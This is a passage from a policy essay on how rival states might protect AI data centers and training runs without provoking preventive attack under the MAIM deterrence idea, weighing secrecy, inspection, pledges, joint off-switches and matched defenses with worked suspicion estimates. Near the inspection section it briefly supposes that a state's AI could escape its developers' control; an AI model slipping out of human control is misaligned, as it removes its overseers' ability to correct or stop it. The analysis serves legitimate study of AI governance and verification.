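If a state reveals its protections only once they are finished, its rival gets no warning period in which to attack. The state has to keep the construction secret until then, which may be difficult. Epoch AI's public database *AI data centers* tracks computing power, electricity use and construction timelines using satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and intelligence agencies can presumably see more.

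A rival that discovers the work midway also learns that the state was hiding it. Suppose that 80% of ambitious states that build protection would conceal the construction, compared with 30% of frightened ones. Protection alone puts the rival's suspicion at 27%. Discovering a secret project raises it to 50%, while an open announcement lowers it to about 10%. At 50%, the rival in the example is at the threshold for attacking. Iran's long silence about the Fordow plant similarly made its peaceful explanation harder to believe.

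An early announcement is therefore the better choice for a state that its rival only mildly suspects. If the rival were initially 80% sure that the state was ambitious, instead of 20%, an open announcement would lower that only to about 63%, and the rival would attack the unfinished site. A state under that much suspicion might do better with secrecy, provided it could finish before anyone noticed.

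Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* studies a similar choice, whether to reveal secret military capabilities. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can potentially be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. By that standard, a state might reveal that it has many interchangeable sites, since it can add more and the rival could not quickly counter them. It would keep a single hidden backup secret, because a missile could destroy it once its location was known.

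The government could also say nothing. This suits dispersal that companies are already carrying out in public, because an official announcement about surviving attack would make a commercial decision look like a military one. But silence would leave rumors unanswered and give up any deterrence the protection could provide.

### Could it leave frontier training exposed?

A state could protect its model weights and civilian services but leave its largest training runs open to interruption. Its rival could then still stop a bid for superintelligence, as MAIM requires. The choice should also help the rival tell a defensive state from one seeking dominance, since the latter would most want to protect its frontier training.

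Unfortunately, much of the security that stops a spy from copying the weights, such as software defenses and staff vetting, will also make it harder for a saboteur to corrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that security will rise across AI projects. It warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks both became infeasible, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which it describes as dangerously unstable. A program that rivals could stop only with missiles would do little to reassure them, so the state would have to leave some less violent way to stop it.

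The state would also have to keep frontier training physically separate from other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends against housing AI chips with other important computing, because cutting power to the site would harm unrelated services. Separation would also let a rival interrupt training without shutting down services such as hospital records.

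Even then, the boundary around frontier training may not last. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while they run, without new training. A state that leaves its training clusters exposed might still make dangerous progress on well-protected computers that run its models.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that the American AI industry is so large and has so much redundancy that it would be hard to make it vulnerable enough to reassure China. Most of it also belongs to private companies, which may not be willing to stay exposed to attack for that purpose.

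### Does inspection reassure or expose?

Inspection could let a state keep its protection and still show that it was hiding nothing alarming. Suppose ambitious states accept inspection with probability 0.1 and frightened states with probability 0.7. Assume also that, among states with the same motives, those that protect their programs are as likely to accept as those that don't.

| What the rival has seen | Ambitious states, out of 20 | Frightened states, out of 80 | Suspicion |
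|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Protection, and the state accepts inspection | 1.8 | 33.6 | 5% |
| Protection, and the state refuses inspection | 16.2 | 14.4 | 53% |

A state that protects its program and admits inspectors looks about as harmless as one that never protected its program. Refusing inspection nearly doubles suspicion. But the independence assumption may be too optimistic, because the states frightened enough to build bunkers may also be the most secretive. If only 20% of these states would accept inspection, accepting would lower suspicion to 16%, and refusing would raise it only slightly, to 30%.

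Iraq shows what can happen when a rival gets this probability wrong. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the agency that had hidden the weapons programs, which also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to refuse even with nothing to hide. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

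Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. Monitoring must be good enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow.

The earlier example shows both effects. The rival attacks a finished program only if *p × q* is above 0.3, where *p* is the chance that an attack works and *q* is the chance that the program is dangerous. Suppose inspectors learn so much about a site's cables, cooling and backup locations that *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If inspection also cuts *q* from 27% to 5%, the product stays at about 0.05 and the rival has no reason to attack. But suspicion can return, and the rival will still know what its inspectors learned. If a new government in the disclosing state pushed *q* up to 60%, the product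 would be 0.54 and the rival would attack. Without the inspections, *p* would still be 0.2 and the product would be 0.12, so the rival would not attack.

Daley expects that inspectors checking the size of an AI training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. The rival could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe go further and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see sensitive economic or military secrets. Their pessimism seems more justified for inspecting what a model can do than for checking whether a site is running a huge training job, which at least needs a lot of chips and power.

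The United States and the Soviet Union eased the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that the United States couldn't accept such inspections at home. The final arrangement included a sensor at one production site that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

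An equivalent for AI would reveal only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a site had trained a model above an agreed size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes data centers that would be cut off from outside networks and release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest AI inspectors that examine code on the premises and report a simple verdict. Daley calls this requirement "filterability" and notes that nobody has shown it would hold up against a hostile state. Such a system may also take too long to build. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

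A state can also accept some inspection but less than its rival wants. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. A rival that receives such a limited offer has to decide whether the other state is nervous or has something to hide.

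Finally, a state with good motives can still lose control of its AI. Suppose inspection persuades a rival that there is only a 5% chance the state is seeking dominance, but the rival thinks a frightened state has a 30% chance of losing control. The rival would then put the chance of danger at about 34%. To reassure a rival that fears an accident, inspectors would have to examine how the developers control their models as well as what they intend to do with them.

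### What would a pledge add?

A protected state can sabotage others with less fear of being sabotaged in return. To ease a rival's worry about this, the state could promise not to attack the rival's AI program, as Michael Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. But a state gives up almost nothing by making this promise. If ambitious and frightened states are equally likely to make it, the promise should not change the rival's suspicion.

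Backing a promise of restraint with an up-front sacrifice may not reassure rivals as much as one would expect. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that an ambitious state gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, because it hopes to dominate everyone afterward. It will therefore accept any up-front sacrifice that a restrained state would. Damage to its reputation might not stop it from breaking the promise later either, because a dominant state has less need of other countries' trust. The penalty has to fall specifically on states that break the promise, and it has to be large even compared with what they would gain from dominance. Inspection has an advantage here because it threatens only states that have something to hide.

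A state could give itself something to lose if it broke its pledge, for example by placing a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its pledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that a stake large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and that chips that look valuable today may be trivial to a state with far more advanced AI. It adds that the state might take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

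A state can also break its pledges about sabotage in secret. The paper suggests tightening congressional oversight of American covert action, where current exceptions let a president limit or delay what lawmakers are told. This could make a broken pledge more likely to become known in the United States, but it would do little to convince Chinese leaders who doubt that Congress would object.

### Could both states hold an off-switch?

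Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches as a cooperative alternative to sabotage. If they worked, a state could protect its program against missiles and hackers while its rival kept an agreed way to stop it. The rival would then have less need to guess at the state's motives, because it could stop the program even if the state were ambitious.

If a shutdown required both governments to agree, an ambitious state would refuse. A switch that either government could use alone would restrain both, but it would also let each damage the other's economy. A compromise would be to stop frontier training by default unless both governments kept renewing permission, and to exempt ordinary services.

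Ansari describes hardware that might support this. Thousands of small security blocks on each chip would hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip would stop unless someone renewed its license. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of a leading AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using similar devices as a trusted third party between states, but the devices would need enclosures that could resist even highly motivated governments. According to an assessment Ansari cites, no working prototype of on-chip metering exists. Chips already in use would also lack the blocks.

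Unplugging a data center is a cruder method that needs no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a rival could confirm the pause from the site's power draw, as long as it also knew about any backup generators. But the rival couldn't use this method to impose a pause, because the operator would have to unplug the site.

An off-switch is also a deliberate weak point. Hackers might find a way to trigger it, and a rival might use it on the first day of a war. A government that protected its program because it feared sabotage may not want to give a rival a reliable means of sabotage.

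### Could the two states protect their programs in step?

Rivals could instead add protection at the same rate, so that neither would face a future in which only the other's program was safe. Protection would also become weaker evidence of ambition, because a frightened state would be expected to match its rival's new protections.

To protect its program without appearing to seek dominance, a state needs defenses that each side can count. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars without inspections because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed, while limits on aircraft failed partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. Bunkers and air defenses would likewise be easier to count than improvements in software security.

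Equal steps may also have unequal effects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each country protected its site, the United States would shelter about 14 times as much computing power. China might ask to protect more sites, and the United States might see that as an attempt to get ahead. If they did agree on a fair ratio, eventually neither could stop the other, the outcome MAIM's defenders want to avoid.
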